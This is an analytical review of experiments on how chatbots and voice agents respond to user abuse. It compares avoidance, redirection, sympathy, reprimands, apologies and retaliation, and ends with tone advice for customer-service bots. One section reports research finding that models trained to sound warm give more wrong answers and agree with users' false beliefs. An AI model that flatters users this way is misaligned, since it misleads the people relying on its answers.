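The crowd evaluation measured how appropriate replies were, so it can't show that users would like a polite agent best. Raters judge appropriateness against a rule for the situation, such as how an employee should behave, but they have no such rule for likability. Silence came second for appropriateness, though few people would call it friendly. A rater can also find a joke amusing but out of place at work, or think a stern reprimand is justified without liking the agent more for it. The two judgements do sometimes agree, as when overly harsh refusals made robots seem both inappropriate and less likable.

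Onlookers also judge a counterattack differently from the abuser it targets, and could see it as better or worse. The abuser has been insulted and still has the original problem. An onlooker may enjoy the comeback or think the user deserved it, but may also worry about being next, as some of the Swedish girls perhaps did, or want the quarrel to end.

Abusers and onlookers differ most clearly over apologies. According to Winkle and colleagues, the empathic agent in the KAIST voice experiment almost always apologised. The results suggest that the people who had abused it found it the most likable and intelligent of the three agents. Among the onlookers, no American or Swedish woman thought the robot should apologise. Abusers may take an apology as an admission that the agent made a mistake, while onlookers may see a female character accepting mistreatment.

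However, the experiments differed in more than the participants' role. The KAIST experiment took place in South Korea, and apologies were also fairly popular with the Japanese onlookers. The onlookers had heard a sexist attack, for which an apology makes less sense than after an ordinary insult about a mistake. To isolate the effect of the role, researchers would have to record people abusing an agent and then have both those people and onlookers from the same country rate its replies.

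## Which replies stop the abuse?

Changing the subject may do more to stop abuse than sympathy or a reprimand. In the largest experiment on real users, people were offensive again in 92% of conversations after a chatbot declined to discuss their remark, but in only 47% when it also raised a new topic. Adding sympathy lowered that figure by a few more points. However, an earlier analysis of the same chatbot found no benefit from changing the subject. Neither study tested insulting the user back.

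### The experiment on Alexa

Li and colleagues ran their field experiment from May to August 2020 on Chirpy Cardinal, a chatbot that Stanford University had entered in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams. Americans who said "let's chat" to an Alexa device reached one of the competing chatbots at random. They didn't know which chatbot they had reached and could leave at any time, according to Stanford's summary of the research. Unlike the KAIST volunteers, they hadn't been asked to be abusive.

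The team used a list of profanities to find offensive remarks in about 6,000 conversations, then picked out the 500 most common ones by hand. During the experiment, the chatbot reacted when a remark matched or ended with one of these. In a test sample, 91.7% of the remarks this method caught were offensive, but it missed more than a third of the offensive remarks. To count later offences, the team flagged any remark that contained an offensive phrase. This looser method missed no offensive remarks in the sample, but about one in six of the remarks it flagged was not offensive.

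The researchers collected 13,276 offensive conversations containing 49,511 offensive remarks, more than half of them sexual. The chatbot used one strategy throughout each conversation, apparently chosen at random. It could avoid the subject ("I'd rather not talk about that"), ask why the user had made the remark, sympathise, or reprimand the user. Some versions added the user's name, and some added a redirect, an explicit change of topic such as "So, who's your favorite musician?"

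The main measure was the re-offence ratio, the share of conversations in which the user was offensive again after the chatbot's reply. The researchers also counted the turns until the next offence and, if there was none, the turns until the conversation ended.

| Reply | Conversations | Re-offence ratio | 95% interval | Turns until next offence | Turns until end if no offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
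| Avoidance | 1,724 | 0.918 | 0.905–0.931 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Avoidance + name | 867 | 0.938 | 0.922–0.954 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Avoidance + redirect | 1,759 | 0.466 | 0.443–0.489 | 7.3 | 13.5 |
| Avoidance + name + redirect | 860 | 0.406 | 0.373–0.439 | 8.6 | 16.3 |
| Reprimand + redirect | 1,859 | 0.471 | 0.448–0.494 | 6.8 | 12.3 |
| Sympathy + redirect | 1,814 | 0.432 | 0.409–0.455 | 6.7 | 13.1 |
| Asking why | 1,755 | 0.952 | 0.942–0.962 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
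| Asking why + name | 836 | 0.947 | 0.932–0.962 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

The eight groups add up to only 11,474 conversations, and Li and colleagues do not say what happened to the other 1,802.

The intervals for the re-offence ratio are about twice as wide as the ones in the paper. Li and colleagues give "confidence intervals" such as ±0.0066 for plain avoidance, but that figure is one standard error:

√(0.918 × 0.082 ÷ 1,724) = 0.0066.

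A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or ±0.013 here. The other seven ratios have the same problem. The effect of redirects is so large that the correction makes no practical difference to it, but the correction matters for the small differences between sympathy, reprimand and avoidance.

### How much of the improvement came from the redirect

Li and colleagues report that their best strategy, sympathy with a redirect, reduced the re-offence ratio from 92% to 43%. That makes sympathy look more powerful than it was, because the starting point was avoidance without a redirect. The fall has two parts:

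- adding a redirect to avoidance: 91.8 − 46.6 = 45.2 percentage points
- replacing avoidance with sympathy: 46.6 − 43.2 = 3.4 percentage points

The redirect therefore accounts for 45.2 of the 48.6 points, or 93%. The experiment had no sympathetic reply without a redirect, so it can't show how well sympathy works alone.

Users kept talking after redirects, so the low re-offence ratios can't be explained by people leaving before they could offend again. Those who did not offend again after a redirect stayed for another 12 to 16 turns on average, while the few who did not offend again after plain avoidance left almost at once. Longer conversations also gave redirected users more chances to offend and the detector more chances to raise a false alarm, so the true benefit of redirects may be larger than the ratios suggest.

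The researchers got the idea of redirecting users from Sheryl Brahnam's work on call centres, where staff who steer an abusive caller to another subject do better than those who ignore the abuse. A redirect also gives the user something else to talk about. After "I'd rather not talk about that", the user has to think of a new topic and may find it easier to repeat the old one.

Not every question discouraged further abuse. Asking users why they had made an offensive comment raised the re-offence ratio by about three points compared with avoidance. The researchers had hoped the question would make people reflect, but their reading of the answers suggested that it invited people to repeat the abuse. Some of those answers may have been sincere explanations that repeated the offensive phrase, which the detector would have counted as another offence.

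These results apply best to a chatbot made for conversation. Someone who wants to talk about sex may accept a question about music instead, but someone swearing because the chatbot booked the wrong flight probably won't.

### Sympathy and reprimands

Sympathy had a 3.5-point advantage over avoidance, before rounding, when both came with a redirect. Li and colleagues call this significant but acknowledge that they did not correct for testing several hypotheses. With four hypotheses, the usual correction lowers the threshold for p from 0.05 to 0.0125. The p-value here is about 0.04, so the result is not significant after correction.

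The researchers did not test sympathy directly against the reprimand, but their figures allow the comparison. The difference is 47.1 − 43.2 = 3.9 points, and its standard error is

√(0.0116² + 0.0116²) = 0.0164, or 1.64 points.

The 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 7.1 points (p = 0.018). Sympathy probably had a small advantage, but this result would not pass the stricter threshold either.

Li and colleagues did not confirm the KAIST finding that empathy works better than counterattacks, though they say they did, because their replies were too different from those in the KAIST study. Their "counter" reply was a calm reprimand, and their "empathetic" one did not address any frustration. The studies also measured different outcomes. The KAIST participants reported guilt and anger, which may or may not lead people to stop.

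The reprimand caused no obvious backlash. Its re-offence ratio was half a point higher than that of avoidance with a redirect, with an interval from about 3 points lower to 4 points higher. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, warn that people who feel an assistant is trying to control them may do the opposite of what it asks. Their evidence includes a study of how Chinese students reacted to positive portrayals of gender, which is quite different from a chatbot objecting to an insult. A long lecture might still provoke the reaction they describe, especially without a redirect.

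Lima and Morisseau describe a 2022 campaign in which Unilever's beauty brand Lux released an add-on that made Alexa and Google Assistant answer insults with insults. There seem to be no published figures on whether users then stopped insulting the assistants.

### Using the person's name

Avoidance with both a redirect and the user's name had the lowest re-offence ratio, 0.406. The researchers had expected names to help because people behave worse when they feel anonymous. But the chatbot could use a name only if the user had volunteered one, and people who introduce themselves to a chatbot may be more cooperative to begin with.

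The group sizes suggest that a little under half the people whose replies didn't use their names had nevertheless given them, if the chatbot chose evenly among the strategies available to each user. If hearing a name has no effect, the results would require a re-offence ratio after a redirect of about 0.52 among people who had not given a name, compared with 0.41 among those who had. That 11-point difference is quite plausible.

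One result counts against this explanation. Without a redirect, people who heard their names offended again slightly more often than the others, which is odd if they were better behaved. But nearly everyone in those groups offended again, so there was little room for a difference. A fair test would include only people who had given their names and use the name with half of them.

Stanford's summary advises chatbots to respond empathetically, redirect the user and use their name whenever possible, but the experiment did not test any reply that did all three.

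### The earlier analysis

*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), a technical description of Chirpy Cardinal, reports an earlier trial of the same eight strategies that had very different results.

| Reply | Earlier analysis | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | 55.4% | 91.8% |
| Avoidance + name | 39.1% | 93.8% |
| Avoidance + redirect | 58.3% | 46.6% |
| Avoidance + name + redirect | 34.6% | 40.6% |
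| Reprimand + redirect | 56.7% | 47.1% |
| Sympathy + redirect | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| Asking why | 52.0% | 95.2% |
| Asking why + name | 63.8% | 94.7% |

In the earlier analysis, users re-offended slightly more often when the chatbot added a redirect to avoidance. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the redirect could still have reduced re-offending modestly, but not by close to 45 points.

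The two sets of results differ by at most 12 points for replies with a redirect, but the figures for replies without one rose by 31 to 55 points. A looser way of detecting offences would probably have raised all the figures, so it can't easily explain this pattern. The chatbot may have handled the turn after a reply without a redirect differently in the two periods. Li and colleagues do not discuss the conflict between the results.

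The 92% for plain avoidance is therefore the least reliable part of the main result, and the true benefit of a redirect could be much smaller than it appeared in the later experiment. The evidence that sympathy works better than a reprimand looks somewhat stronger because both analyses found this, with a gap of 10.6 points in the earlier one. Redirects that used the person's name also did well in both, though this could reflect differences between people who give a name and those who don't.

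Even a reliable re-offence ratio would leave out much of what matters. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) cautions that replies which do well on this measure may fall short in other ways. For example, Li and colleagues themselves echo UNESCO's criticism that a female-voiced agent that changes the subject without objecting may suggest to users that sexual harassment of women will go unnoticed too. The ratio also covers only a single conversation, so it cannot show whether someone resumes the abuse the next day.

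### Evidence from language models

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned different replies to abusive users of a language model and counted how many were abusive again. Guey and colleagues tested eight current models, but their test cannot show which replies stop abuse because the "user" was a script that sent the next insult regardless of the model's reply.

The best available evidence comes from the chat logs analysed by Zeng and colleagues. Besides the link with apologies described earlier, they found that the odds of a hostile message were about twice as high after a refusal as after other replies, controlling for apologies, the length of the previous reply and the stage of the conversation. The odds were still 1.7 times as high after also controlling for whether the user's previous message had been hostile.

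This fits Li and colleagues' results, because a refusal resembles avoidance without a redirect. But language models mostly refuse people who ask for something forbidden, and those people may be more hostile however the model replies. Zeng and colleagues make no causal claim and call for a randomised test. Meanwhile, they suggest that developers treat an apology that leaves the problem unsolved as a sign that the answer needs improving, not as a reason to apologise again.

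Language models have had little success with people who abuse others online. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) contacted Reddit users whose comments moderators had removed as toxic, and 893 took part. Some talked to one of five versions of a GPT-based chatbot, which used approaches such as telling stories, appealing to the community's norms or encouraging reflection. A control group agreed to take part but did not talk to the chatbot.

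About a fifth of participants reflected on their behaviour to some extent, and some expressed remorse. About a fifth of conversations included hostility towards the chatbot. Reflection reached 38% in one version, and hostility fell to 11% in another. But over the following month, no version significantly reduced toxic behaviour compared with the control group.

The experiment divided participants into six groups, so it could have missed a small improvement. It also concerned abuse of people, which may be harder to change than abuse of a chatbot. Still, its result is a reason not to treat guilt after an empathic reply as evidence that someone will behave better. Foote and colleagues found that people with a more hostile history were less likely to have a positive conversation, so the chatbot may have reached mainly people whose behavior least needed to change.

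### Does abusing an agent carry over to people?

Stopping abuse matters more if insulting machines makes people nastier to each other. Shouting at a chatbot might relieve someone's anger, so that they shout less at people, or it might be practice for shouting at people. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, a review, considers practice more likely. *If it doesn’t have a soul, it doesn’t hurt?* agrees, because research has repeatedly failed to show that venting reduces aggression. However, its own data come from a single point in time, so they cannot show cause and effect.

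People who abuse machines seem to be more abusive in general. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) found that Twitter users who were abusive about robots were also abusive more often in their other tweets. This pattern could appear even if abusing machines doesn't make people more abusive towards others, because an antisocial person may insult everyone and everything.

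The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026). The researchers recruited American workers who supervise others and had them use GPT-4o to write a public statement about a dangerous toy and to discuss whether the company should warn its customers. They told each person to praise the model, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral. Participants then wrote an email, without AI, to Jamie, a fictional subordinate who had forgotten a critical testing step on a recently released product. A hidden request in the instructions to use the word "oblivious" identified 19 people who had pasted them into an AI.

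Two raters who did not know the groups scored the remaining 151 emails from 1 to 5.

| Quality of the email | After blaming the model | After praising the model |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 |
| Hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 |

Bernays and colleagues conclude that blaming ChatGPT makes people more hostile to others. But they report differences only between blame and praise, so praising the model may have made people kinder while blaming it changed nothing. They report no such effect for people who expressed anger, although anger is closer to abuse than blame is. Participants wrote the email soon afterwards, again in response to poor work, so they may also have thought the researchers wanted them to keep the same tone. An email written a week later, for an apparently unrelated study, would be better evidence.

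Other experiments suggest that dealing with machines can affect how people treat each other even without any abuse. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies, with 1,261 people in total, in which participants who had worked with an AI rated another person's work more negatively than those who thought they had worked with a human. A test of the effect of abuse would therefore need to compare abusive users with polite users of the same chatbot, not with people who hadn't used a chatbot.

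Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, studied 4,171 people playing a game in which each player gains by being selfish but both do better if they both cooperate. Participants played ten rounds with a partner described as either a bot or a human, though a program made the moves in both cases. They then played ten rounds with a real person. In the first of two experiments, the odds of cooperating with that person were about half as high among people who thought they had just played with a bot.

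The program's behaviour also affected how people treated the next person. Compared with people paired with a program that moved at random, those paired with one that was always selfish became less cooperative. Those paired with one that copied their last move, returning both cooperation and selfishness, became more cooperative. Firm treatment by a machine can evidently go together with better behaviour towards people. But the copying program also rewarded cooperation, whereas a chatbot that only returns insults at most punishes abuse.

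Lima and Morisseau think there is only weak evidence that abuse of assistants spreads to people. They compare the worry with earlier fears about violent video games, which researchers have largely reassessed, and call for controlled experiments along with studies that follow people over time. Such studies could also vary how the agent replies, since nobody seems to have tested whether sympathy, a reprimand or a change of subject affects how abusive users treat the next person they meet.

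## What tone should a designer choose?

A calm, brief and practical tone is usually best. When someone insults a chatbot over a mistake, the reply should briefly acknowledge the trouble and either correct the mistake or explain what happens next. If the insults continue, the chatbot can ask the user to stop but should not insult them back. No one seems to have tested this whole combination on angry users, so the advice is an inference from experiments on its parts.

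### Goals that conflict

A reply that serves one of a company's goals can work against another.

| Goal | What seems to help | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Being liked | Friendly, sympathetic wording | Onlookers may think the agent submissive |
| Seeming human | Emotion, including disapproval | Users may expect more and resent errors more |
| Ending the abuse | A change of subject | A real complaint may go unanswered |
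| Helping a frustrated user | A correction, whatever the user's manners | The user may learn that abuse gets results |
| Not condoning abuse | A calm objection | A user with a real grievance may feel lectured |

How to rank these goals depends on what the product is for, so the evidence alone can't settle it. In customer service, helping should usually come first, because much of the abuse there starts with a problem the user still has. Seeming human is the easiest goal to give up there, since a person who wants a refund doesn't need the chatbot to have a personality. It matters more in a companion app.

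### When empathy helps

The KAIST experiments favoured empathy, but their participants abused the agents on request. Experiments with people who were upset are less encouraging.

In *The Impact of Empathy in Conversational AI*, Brunswicker, Rashidian and colleagues (2024) asked 277 people from Chicago to imagine that a landlord had kept their deposit. Participants then got legal advice from an empathic chatbot, a plain chatbot or a page of frequently asked questions. Both chatbots used the same legal reasoning, but the empathic one added phrases such as "Let us think this through" and told users that it cared about them. To make half of the participants angry, the researchers added capital letters, extra exclamation marks and details such as broken heating in winter to their version of the story. The table shows how much participants trusted the advice, apparently as a total out of 28.

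| Source of advice | Calm participants | Angry participants |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic chatbot | 17.6 | 15.2 |
| Plain chatbot | 15.6 | 15.7 |
| Page of questions | 16.3 | 16.8 |

Empathic wording raised trust by 2 points among calm people. Among angry people, trust was half a point lower with the empathic chatbot than with the plain one, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Anger seems to have cancelled the benefit of empathy, but the experiment does not show that empathy did harm. The result needs repeating because the paper is inconsistent about which groups read the angry version. The anger was also directed at a landlord, not at the chatbot.

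Chatbot empathy had a clearer drawback in three customer-service experiments, including one with a live language model. According to the University of South Florida (2026), Dezhi Yin and other researchers had chatbots acknowledge and mirror customers' negative emotions. This often provoked reactance, the irritation people feel when something threatens their control or oversteps a boundary. Yin said that empathy from a chatbot "can feel intrusive and undermine trust".

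A designer might avoid this reaction by having the agent acknowledge the problem instead of the emotion. For example, the agent could say "You've asked twice and still don't have your money", which shows that it has followed the complaint. An angry person may resent "I can hear how angry you are", even when it is true, because it makes a claim about what they feel. Neither experiment compared these two kinds of sentence, so this is a guess that a company should test.

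### Is simulated empathy wrong?

An empathic reply could also be wrong even if users like it. Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) argue in *Computer says "No"* that chatbots should not try to regulate people's emotions at all.

They first argue that empathic responses from a chatbot are deceptive. Empathy means understanding and sharing another person's emotion. They say a chatbot can do neither, so one that responds empathically is pretending to be something like a human.

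They then argue that even a chatbot that identified emotions correctly couldn't tell which ones to encourage. An emotion can be inappropriate in several ways. Fear doesn't fit a situation if there is no danger. Fear of tsunamis fits, but is unreasonable if it comes from believing that tsunamis cause genetic mutations. Anger at a gunman may be reasonable but unwise to show. Pleasure in another person's pain may be morally objectionable. A friend can weigh all this using what they know of someone's character, and might encourage anger in a person who rarely stands up for themselves, whereas a chatbot that soothes every painful emotion makes no such judgement.

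Soothing users' anger can also remove a reason to act. Anger makes people notice injustice and moves them to do something about it, such as complaining when a manager denies someone a promotion because of their gender. Finally, a chatbot cannot be morally responsible for the result of handling someone's emotions badly, as a person would be.

Sympathy can be the wrong response to abuse, whether or not the user's anger is justified. If a company owes a customer money, the customer has good reason to be angry, and a chatbot that soothes them without paying mainly serves the company. If a user is angry because the chatbot refused a sexual demand, sympathy could suggest that the anger is justified.

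Whether a chatbot's sympathy is deceptive depends on the wording. "My heart breaks for you" claims a feeling, while "That's a long time to wait for $40" does not. Most users know that they are talking to a machine, although many in the ten-country study still rated it as conscious. A designer can answer much of the charge of deception by banning claims to feelings but allowing statements about the user's situation.

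A chatbot can also accept a user's emotion without accepting how the user acts on it, as in "It's reasonable to be annoyed about the refund, but please stop calling me names." The chatbot must still judge whether the annoyance is reasonable. Current models can draw on much more of a conversation than chatbots could in 2022, but recognising that a user is angry is not enough to tell whether the anger is justified.

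Every reply a chatbot can give affects the user's emotions to some extent, even if it avoids empathy. A curt reply or silence, for example, can make an angry person angrier. The company that chose the tone can take responsibility for a bad reply, as it does for a script it gives to human staff, but this does not settle how a user could hold the company accountable.

Curry and Cercas Curry mention an alternative that the psychologist Paul Bloom favours, "rational compassion", which means caring about people's good from more of a distance, without sharing their feelings. A chatbot that took this approach would work on the problem and say little about emotions. The customer-service experiments suggest the same approach for a different reason, which is that upset people may dislike having their feelings mirrored.

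### Firmness without retaliation

A firm reply makes clear that the abuse is unwelcome and avoids the submissive persona that UNESCO criticised. Onlookers rate polite refusals highly, and reprimands did not noticeably provoke people in the Alexa experiment.

An agent can also object to abuse and keep working. In the final replies of the repeated-abuse test by Guey and colleagues, GPT-5.5 objected to the user's tone in 36 of 48 cases and did some work on a task in 38, so it did both in at least 26 (36 + 38 − 48 = 26). Grok 4.5 objected in 36 and did some work in 44, so it did both in at least 32. The researchers did not check whether the work was correct.

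An agent can stand up for itself without insulting the user. In the Swedish video experiment, girls found the robot that argued with the boy more credible than the one that insulted him. The main arguments for insults are that some people laugh at a rude machine and that an agent that returns an insult doesn't seem submissive.

One reason not to retaliate is that an agent will sometimes misidentify abuse. If an agent had retaliated against every message that the word list used by Zeng and colleagues flagged for swearing, it would have been wrong nearly eight times for each time it was right. A language model should make fewer mistakes than a word list. When it does make one, an unnecessary "sorry" would only be a small annoyance, but an insult could badly hurt a child or a person in crisis, and the agent often can't tell who is typing.

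Retaliation also gives the user something new to be angry about and invites another insult. The company risks having a screenshot of the agent's reply circulate without the message that provoked it. The Bing and Gemini incidents show how much attention a hostile chatbot can attract.

Staying calm does not always keep a conversation going. In Foote and colleagues' experiment on toxic Reddit users, the chatbots typically remained calm when participants swore, dismissed them or tried to make them break their rules. Some participants returned to the subject, but many others gave up and left. Style made some difference, as 29% of conversations with the first three versions of the chatbot included hostility, compared with 11% for two later versions. The later versions ran in a separate wave of the study, so the participants may have differed too.

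### Apologies for mistakes

Because errors provoke so much abuse, the apology may matter more than the response to the insult. In the study by Ashktorab and colleagues, the chatbot gave the fictional user Alice the wrong time for a booking, suggested nursing or teaching because she was a woman, or invented a source for her research. Participants compared three kinds of apology for each mistake:

- A rote apology said only "I'm sorry."
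- An explanatory apology added a cause, such as a missed time difference.
- An empathic apology began "I'm so sorry" and described the trouble that the mistake might have caused.

The same correction followed every apology for a given mistake.

| Mistake | Order of preference | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Stereotyped career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic above both others |
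| Invented source | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. But 12% of those who rejected one thought it made excuses or shifted the blame, and some felt this way about the apology that blamed biased training data for the career advice. Those who rejected empathic apologies most often complained of unnecessary information, and a few found them insincere, patronising or grovelling. Among those who preferred the rote apology, 61% liked it for being short.

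Preferences also varied from person to person. People who enjoyed small talk with chatbots were more likely to choose empathic apologies, and those who wanted to understand and control a chatbot were more likely to choose explanations. Surprisingly, people who thought chatbots had less capacity to think and understand others were also more likely to choose empathy.

These results suggest a short apology that names the cause, accepts the blame and fixes the mistake, such as "I'm sorry, I used the wrong time zone. Your table is at 6 p.m." Ashktorab and colleagues cite earlier research in which robots that apologised and offered a plan to fix the error seemed more capable. But a language model should give a cause only if it has evidence of one, because it may otherwise generate a plausible but false explanation.

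The study can't show how well an apology calms an abusive person, because participants only read a conversation in which Alice was never abusive and always got what she needed. In the chat logs that Zeng and colleagues studied, hostility was less common after longer replies, even after they accounted for apologies and refusals. This may be because longer replies more often contained a useful answer.

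### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

A pleasant tone is not worth having if it makes the answers worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that a warmer tone can have this effect. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style. The instructions, given in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to validate the user's feelings and sound like a trusted friend, but keep every fact unchanged.

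The researchers trained five models on the warmer replies, ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o, and tested them on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points.) The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Anger did not change the gap significantly, so a warm model seems no less accurate with an angry user than with a calm one, but it still makes more mistakes than the original.

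Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on a larger set of similar conversations, once with warm replies and once with the original ones. Training on the original replies often lowered scores as much. Llama's score on common falsehoods, for instance, fell from 74% to 65% with either kind of reply. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the loss comes from training on conversations unlike the test tasks, whatever the tone of the conversations.

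Ibrahim and colleagues had tried to rule this out by training three of their models on the same conversations in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth itself was the cause. Both findings could be right, because small models may lose accuracy more easily from any retraining. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), while the cold-style test used larger ones.

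Shi and colleagues also trained the models to match their tone to the task: direct about maths, firm when a user was wrong, professional about medicine and warm in emotional support. The table shows how the models scored on a test of honesty under pressure.

| Model | Original | Warm everywhere | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
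| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Matching the tone was better than being warm everywhere for all three models, but only Qwen3 became more honest than it was originally. Matching also didn't solve the problem of flattery. On a test of whether models go along with the user's opinions, Llama resisted in only 9.6% of cases after this training, up from 3.7%.

Many companies set a chatbot's tone through instructions instead of training. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructions to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects on accuracy than training did. In Shi and colleagues' tests, an instruction to be warm everywhere cut GPT-4o mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%. An instruction to save warmth for emotional matters gave the best trivia score of the eight instructions they tried.

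These models are no longer the newest, and none of the tests involved a customer insulting the agent. In practice, a warm refund assistant might agree with a customer who wrongly insists that the shop accepts returns for 90 days. A designer should test the chatbot's accuracy in the tone it will use, with users who are angry and mistaken.

### A failed refund

Suppose a shop's chatbot tries to refund $40, but the payment fails because the customer's card has expired. The customer writes, "Failed again, you useless piece of shit." To compare tones fairly, every reply should end with the same sentence: "The card has expired, so which one should I use instead?" The table gives four possible openings.

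| Style | Opening | What the evidence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | "I can't respond to that." | Low ratings from the customer for capability, though onlookers may find it acceptable |
| Empathic | "I'm sorry. You've tried twice and still don't have your money." | Less anger and higher ratings than the avoiding or counterattacking reply, but some risk of irritation |
| Firm | "I'll help with this, but please don't insult me." | Approval from onlookers and probably no more abuse than after avoidance, but unknown ratings from the customer |
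| Counterattacking | "Try reading the date on your card, genius." | More anger than after empathy, low approval from onlookers and a laugh from some people |

These predictions are uncertain because most of the experiments behind them tested replies without the useful sentence. Tone may matter less once the customer has a way to get the money.

For a first outburst, the best reply is probably a shorter version of the empathic one: "I'm sorry, that failed because the card has expired. Which one should I use instead?" This reply ignores the insult, which was a reaction to a real failure, and doesn't describe the customer's feelings. The closing question may also work somewhat like the redirects in the Alexa experiment.

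If the insults continue, the chatbot can add one firm sentence: "I'm still working on your refund, so please stop the insults." It should not make the refund depend on an apology, because the shop owes the money to rude customers too. If the chatbot cannot fix the problem, it should say so and pass the case to a person, with a summary so the customer doesn't have to explain it again.

When a customer isn't entitled to a refund, the chatbot should give the decision, the reason and a way to appeal. Extra sympathy is riskiest here, because the customer wants money rather than sympathy, and a chatbot designed to please might promise a refund that the shop won't pay.

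### Sexual harassment and distress

Repeated sexual harassment usually doesn't involve a complaint, so there is nothing for the agent to sympathize with, and an apology would wrongly suggest that the agent had caused the problem. It is better to refuse briefly and offer to return to the task: "I won't take part in sexual conversation. I can still help with your order." The agent shouldn't ask why the user said it, since that seemed to invite more abuse in the Alexa experiment. It should also avoid witty comebacks, which could turn harassment into a game. If the user persists, the company can end or restrict the conversation.

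A user in distress may be just as offensive but need the opposite treatment. Suppose someone writes, "You're useless like everyone else. I don't want to be here any more." The possibility that this person is suicidal matters far more than the insult. The chatbot should ask directly whether they are thinking of ending their life, tell them how to reach emergency help or a crisis line, and stay in the conversation. A reprimand could shame them, and ending the chat could cut them off. No experiment described here tested replies to abusive people in crisis, so this advice rests on the judgment that missing a real danger would be much worse than overlooking an insult.

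An agent can also overreact to emotional language. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to medical questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. It sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering. Someone frightened about a drug they have taken may need support, but they also need the right information about it.

Warmth and accuracy conflict most here, because the warm models lost the most accuracy with sad users. Designers should test sad and desperate messages separately from angry ones, and have specialists check both the facts and the safety advice.

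### How to test a tone

A company should measure ratings, further abuse and task success in the same experiment, because a reply that people like might leave their problems unsolved, and a reply that reduces abuse might do so by driving people away.

The refund chatbot would suit the kind of experiment suggested earlier, in which a built-in mistake provokes real anger and the software assigns a response style at random. The chatbot would fail to process a payment, then respond in an avoiding, empathic or firm style, giving the same correction in each. Researchers would warn participants that the service might be frustrating. They could add a counterattacking reply for volunteers who had agreed to receive insults, but should not try it on ordinary customers.

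They would then record:

- **Ratings.** Participants rate the agent's human-likeness, intelligence and likability. They also name the attitude behind its reply, as a test of tone clarity. A separate group of onlookers rates the same conversations.
- **Further abuse.** People who don't know which style the agent used read the later messages and mark any abuse aimed at it. The researchers also invite participants back a week later to see whether the abuse resumes.
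- **Task success.** The researchers check whether the participant received the correct refund. An offer of help should not count unless the refund follows.

The researchers must also count everyone who leaves. The invented results below show why.

| Result | Empathic reply | Firm reply |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive users | 350 | 350 |
| Average likability, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Abusive again | 105 (30%) | 70 (20%) |
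| Left without a refund | 35 (10%) | 105 (30%) |
| Received the correct refund | 280 (80%) | 210 (60%) |

The firm reply appears to reduce abuse, but it drove away three times as many people, who then had no chance to be abusive again. Paying participants to complete the questionnaire even if they leave the chat would keep the ratings from reflecting only the most patient users.

Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in further abuse from 40% to 30%, at the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of abusive users needed for each reply is

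n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 353.

If 10% of participants became abusive after the failed payment, the researchers would need about 3,500 participants for each reply, and more if they corrected for comparing several replies. They could reduce the number by building in more errors, but that would make the service less realistic.

The researchers could also show some polite participants the firm reply after an ordinary complaint, to learn how much harm a chatbot does by mistaking it for abuse. They could have some participants make a false claim about the refund policy, to see whether the empathic chatbot agrees with it more often than the others do.

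The company should decide how to weigh the results before it sees them. For a refund service, it could first rule out any reply whose rate of further abuse is more than five percentage points above the lowest. From the rest, it could choose the reply that gets the most people their correct refund, and use likability to break a tie. A companion app might give likability more weight but would still need a minimum standard for accuracy and safety.
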